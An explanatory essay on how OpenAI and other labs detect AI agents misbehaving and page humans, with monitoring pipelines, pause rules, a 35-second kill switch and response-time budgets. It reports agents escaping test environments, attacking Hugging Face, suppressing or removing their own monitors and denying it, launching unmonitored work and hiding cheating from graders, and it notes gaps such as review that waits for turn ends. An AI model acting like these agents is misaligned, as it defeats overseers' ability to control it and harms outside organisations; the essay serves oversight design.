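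That is six or seven moderate alerts a day, from fewer than one session in 10,000, so a small team could have read them all. But nobody had to answer a real top-level alert in those five months.

The March system was also better at finding problems than at interrupting them. If an agent worked for six hours, the review might arrive six and a half hours after its first bad step. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code* (2026) reports that researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI noted that a warning could come after colleagues had already accepted the agent's code.

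The monitor covered about 99.9% of OpenAI's internal coding traffic, but not the test whose agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's accounts differ on how much of its training it was monitoring. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 August, lists the most advanced training runs among the earlier priorities. OpenAI's technical report, published eight days later, emphasizes internal coding rather than research. The warnings of late May arose in training. If monitors were running there, they either missed the agents' message board or raised a flag that led to no action.

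### The August rules

After the intrusion, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and wrote new rules for alerts. It now aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging something concerning. If an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour, and they can end the experiment. If they cannot prove within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

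The August rule requires whoever wants to continue a run to show that the alert is false. The on-call staff who let the test continue on 27 June could not have done this, because the flag was true. An engineer who thinks an alert is 70% likely to be a false alarm might previously have let the run continue, but now has to pause it. This makes sense because a pause does much less harm than a break-in.

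The rule still depends on how people read "conclusively". The research team gets the page too, and some of its members may badly want the run to finish. OpenAI could require a written reason for continuing and have someone outside the project approve it. The agent can also keep working for up to half an hour while the teams investigate, which an immediate pause would prevent.

In August, OpenAI was also building software to terminate an evaluation if the people it paged didn't respond within "a short period". The software would also have to enforce the 30-minute limit to help when a responder acknowledges the page but then can't decide.

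The new monitoring applied to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol could use tools. On 7 August, OpenAI judged that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking ability, and it then extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. For every $100 OpenAI spends on running the monitored models, it spends roughly another $20 on computing to monitor them.

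### One alert through the October pipeline

On 29 October OpenAI published a fuller description of how a first suspicion leads to a page. The suspicion might arise, for example, when an agent taking a test begins to explore a server unrelated to its task.

Small classifiers called activation probes check the model's internal activity for worrying patterns as it works. If they miss our agent, it still has a 5% chance of being passed on in the random sample of unflagged traffic.

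How useful that sample is depends on how many agents are misbehaving. If it picks sessions independently, the chance of catching at least one of *n* sessions that the probes have missed is:

*1 − 0.95ⁿ*

The chance that the sample includes at least one relevant session is 5% if there is one such session, just over half if there are 14, and 99% if there are 90. The sample would almost certainly have included some of the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face, but it would probably miss a single agent behaving in a new way.

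An AI model then checks the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. Diario TI reports that this reviewer gets the same context the agent had when it acted. If the reviewer finds something suspicious, it passes the case to an investigating agent, which can read the whole history and run code in an isolated environment to test the evidence.

The investigator can also look up what the test was for, which should help when hacking is part of the assignment, as it was in June. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains that OpenAI uses separate investigators for security and alignment. The security investigator looks for events that may need intervention, such as an agent leaving its test environment, while the alignment investigator looks for behaviour worth studying. Our agent's wandering could be relevant to both, but only a security finding justifies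 waking somebody.

For sensitive work, the system then compares the agent's transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person. These records are the kind of independent evidence that the Pentagon's second screen failed to provide in 1980. The most urgent alerts go to the security and training teams.

OpenAI does not use the probes on its most advanced training runs or on internal use of Codex, its coding agent. NDTV Profit attributes this to the probes' sensitivity. The AI reviewer reads this traffic directly, which is more thorough, but only when the agent finishes a turn or condenses its notes to free up working memory. Turns can be long, so for now an agent that keeps working without a break can delay its own review. OpenAI is moving towards checks at most 30 minutes apart.

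### What the replay shows

OpenAI tested the new monitors on its records of the July intrusion. Business Today reported that they would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face.

It isn't clear which escape OpenAI used to calculate the margin of "more than 30 hours". Agents reached the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July, some 76 hours before the first confidential data left Hugging Face. The margin fits the escape on 9 July better. If OpenAI used that one, the replay may provide little information about activity on 8 July, when an alert would have given responders two or three days instead of one.

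Either way, 30 hours is plenty of time to wake an engineer and stop a test. The replay is good evidence that the monitors now detect this behaviour and that monitoring the tests would have been worthwhile. It is weaker evidence that they would catch the next incident, because OpenAI built the system after studying this one. A fairer test would use an incident that the monitor's developers had never seen.

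A recording also can't show what the responders would have done. They might have traced the alert to the test and let the test continue, as on 27 June. Replaying one incident also doesn't show how many harmless runs the same settings would have flagged that week. OpenAI could find out by replaying everything its agents did in early July and counting the pages. The responders would probably have taken the attack seriously if it produced one page among three, but it would have been much easier to dismiss as one among 300.

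### What happened on 20 September

By then, a real escape had tested the system. On Sunday 20 September, an agent in training that wasn't supposed to have live internet access reached a public chatbot. It later sent 18 more questions, four of which asked how to reach more of the web. The monitor flagged the escape within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, but OpenAI took about another two and a half hours to stop the run.

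Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the run had not stopped automatically as expected, which caused confusion about whether it should have been stopped. So the delay seems to have come largely from deciding whether to stop the run. An escape to the internet surely ought to trigger a top-level alert, and if this one did, the August rule called for a pause about two hours earlier.

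Responders who expect software to stop a dangerous run may assume that a run still going has passed the software's checks. The page should therefore report what the software tried to do: "AUTOMATIC STOP FAILED. The agent is still running. Pause it now." The 30-minute limit should also apply regardless of what responders expected the software to do.

OpenAI afterwards paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Kahn (2026) wrote in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the incident was the first unauthorised internet access OpenAI had reported since announcing its August improvements. The company resumed training on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

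The case proves that an alert can get from the monitor to a person within 20 minutes on a Sunday, but not how often that happens. A monitor that caught only one escape in 20 would still have a 5% chance of catching the first one. To be 95% confident that the system catches at least 95% of escapes, OpenAI would need to see it catch 59 in a row, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. Because nobody wants 59 real escapes, most of this evidence has to come from planted ones, which need to be varied.

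Escapes that the monitor misses don't appear in its record either. Kahn reported that the research firm Transluce had found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange that same weekend, on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not replied to questions about it. If Transluce is right, it would be useful to know whether any monitor raised an alert.

### A stop within 35 seconds

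On 9 November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central service that can cut off any research job. Each job gets an identification number, and before producing more output for a job, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that once somebody orders a stop, the model stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds. The delay exists because the software briefly stores recent permissions to cope with the number of requests. OpenAI is trying to remove the delay.

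The stop works at the point where every job must request the model's output, so it doesn't depend on the job's own code, which researchers constantly rewrite. If Control Room fails, the software refuses all requests, so a fault in that one service can halt research across the company. Permissions that expire unless a server renews them carry the same risk.

A monitor can trigger the stop without waiting for a person. If that had worked on 20 September, the run could have ended within a minute of the flag. Giving the same confused responders a faster way to stop the run would have changed very little.

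CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* cautions that the 35 seconds start only when Control Room receives the order, and that the underlying research process may keep running after it loses access to the model. A copying program that the agent had already started might therefore continue on its own. A responder still has to check the network traffic, and may need to cut the connection and replace stolen credentials. CIOL also notes that OpenAI has not published how often it has used Control Room or how many stops were false alarms.

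In the invented Sunday incident, the engineer made the decision to stop the agent at 3:40 a.m. and then needed eight minutes to do it. Control Room would have stopped the agent's output before 3:41. That would have saved more than seven minutes, but the engineer had already spent 30 minutes understanding the page and deciding what to do.

### When agents interfere with alerts

In October, OpenAI disclosed the case of the agent that suppressed its monitor's alerts and a second case, in which an agent removed a monitor and then denied it. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* dates the cases to 3 and 6 October and reports that no outside service was hacked.

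Neither case was graded P0, the only level at which OpenAI pages its security team immediately, and neither run stopped automatically. Help Net Security also reported that OpenAI had seen several cases in which a monitored agent launched new work with the monitoring turned off.

OpenAI doesn't yet know whether its models failed to understand why monitoring matters or have some tendency to avoid it. The answer makes little difference to the design of an alert channel, because the responder gets no alert in either case.

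Suppose an alert channel fails 1% of the time on ordinary days. If agents silence it in half of the incidents they cause, and it otherwise fails at its usual rate, the chance of silence during an incident is:

*0.5 + (0.5 × 0.01) = 0.505, or about 51%*

The 1% the company measures in its tests would be almost irrelevant. This is a common-cause failure, with the agent as the cause, and a second phone or another paging supplier won't fix it.

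A monitored agent must have no control over how alerts about it are raised and delivered, including whether the monitor runs, which records it reads, who receives its findings and what severity they are assigned. The agent shouldn't be able to edit the test that checks those settings or send the heartbeat that is supposed to prove they work. Anything the agent launches needs the same protection from the start, without relying on the agent to request it.

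Keeping records out of an agent's reach seems to help. When OpenAI reviewed the models behind the July intrusion, it found that they had sometimes tried to hide cheating from the software that graded them. None of the known attempts to alter records of their actions affected the logs that OpenAI's graders and monitors ultimately read, according to the technical report. But those logs may not stay safe, because the agents that read OpenAI's secrets on 19 July also obtained credentials for a security monitoring tool.

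OpenAI first gave more specific instructions to Auto-Review, an AI reviewer that checks what the company's coding agents do. This may catch more attempts to get around security measures, but Auto-Review was already supposed to block them. OpenAI has also planned a stronger measure, which would require an approved argument for how each kind of work is monitored and automatically terminate any work that doesn't meet this requirement. An agent could still launch unmonitored work, but it would be terminated before it ran for long.

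Whether the October cases warranted a page is debatable. Agents that maintain software will often have legitimate reasons to change monitoring code, and if each change woke the security team, its members would soon learn to ignore these alerts. But when a channel goes silent, a more serious problem could be going undetected. A reasonable compromise is to block the change automatically and open a ticket, then page someone if the change has taken effect or the heartbeat has stopped.

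### What other developers publish

OpenAI has given more detail about its paging than its main competitors. According to the June account in Help Net Security, Anthropic checks its internal coding agents in several layers after each session ends, and people read roughly 30 summaries a week. Pistillo and colleagues later put the number of transcripts at about 50. These figures describe routine review. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published how quickly someone must answer an urgent alert about one of its own agents, or what happens if nobody does.

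Google DeepMind published a roadmap in June for monitoring agents that write code and act on its internal systems. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, quote its warning that containing and overseeing such agents will take "increasingly costly measures". Google has published a five-minute limit for answering pages about urgent online services, but it doesn't appear to have published an equivalent for DeepMind's agents. Meta doesn't seem to have published paging times for its agents either. Srikumar and Nguyen report that in March one of Meta's agents exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it.

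The Oxford and SaferAI researchers compared public documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and found no named person or team with the power to pause or restrict a model. They found a named role that could approve a model's temporary use before an audit had finished, but none responsible for withdrawing it. The companies may well have assigned these responsibilities internally. OpenAI's promise to clarify who decides on pauses and restarts suggests that its staff needed a clearer answer. Outside tests of the monitors at OpenAI and Anthropic don't cover the people who answer alerts, so they don't show who can make these decisions.

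Companies have a legitimate reason to keep the monitor's schedule secret, because an attacker or a capable agent that knew the times of the checks could act between them. They could still publish how long a responder takes to answer, the share of drills that end in a pause within the limit, and the job title of the person who can order a pause, since this information would be much less useful to an intruder.

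### When a person is too slow to come first

The time budget below adds up OpenAI's limits. It assumes that checks run 30 minutes apart, as OpenAI intends, and that each step takes as long as the limits allow.

| Step | Longest time |
|---|---|
| Wait for the next check | 30 minutes |
| Issue the alert | 30 minutes |
| Decide whether the flag is false | 30 minutes |
| Stop the model's output | 35 seconds |
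| Total | 90 minutes 35 seconds |

The system should usually be faster, as the 15-minute flag in September was. But the agent in the Sunday incident needed only 75 minutes, so a team could meet every limit and still stop it 15 minutes too late.

A hypothetical agent needs ten minutes to copy a file of customers' passwords. If checks run every 30 minutes and the copying starts at a random moment, there is a one-in-three chance that a check falls within those ten minutes. Even if a check flags the agent as soon as the copying starts, the engineer will be too late to stop it, because delivering the page takes one minute, waking the engineer takes six, and pausing the agent takes five, for a total of 12 minutes.

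An automatic stop does better, but only if the checks are frequent. If the AI reviewers need two minutes and Control Room takes its full 35 seconds, a check has to happen within the first 7 minutes 25 seconds of copying, which has about a one in four chance. With checks every five minutes, one always happens in time, and the agent stops within 7 minutes 35 seconds of starting to copy. Part of the file has been copied by then, so the company still has to replace passwords.

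More frequent checks use more computing power. They are probably worth it for an agent that can reach passwords or other companies' systems, and wasteful for one that can only edit a spreadsheet. OpenAI's probes can monitor a model continuously, but training runs and coding agents without them depend on the slower reviewer.

A person can be the first defence only if the slowest plausible response still fits. Allow 15 minutes for detection, one for delivery, 25 for waking on a bad night and five to pause the agent, and the total is 46 minutes. One unanswered page with a five-minute timer raises it to 51. For harm that could arrive in less than about an hour, the automatic stop should therefore come first:

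| Time to serious harm | First defence | The responder's job |
|---|---|---|
| Under a minute | Limits on the agent, or approval before it acts | Repair the damage and warn others |
| A minute to about an hour | Automatic stop, with a page at the same moment | Check that everything has stopped |
| Hours | Page, with an automatic pause if nobody acts | Pause the agent, then investigate |
| Days | Ticket with a named owner | Investigate in working hours |

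The boundaries would be different for a company with staff awake at all hours. In September a person picked up the alert in three minutes, and someone with a pause button and clear authority could have ended the run soon after.

After a successful automatic stop, the company can reasonably let responders sleep if independent records show that the agent never left its test environment. If the agent may have taken passwords or entered another organisation's system, the page should still go out immediately, because any stolen passwords remain usable and the other organisation may not know that it has to replace them.
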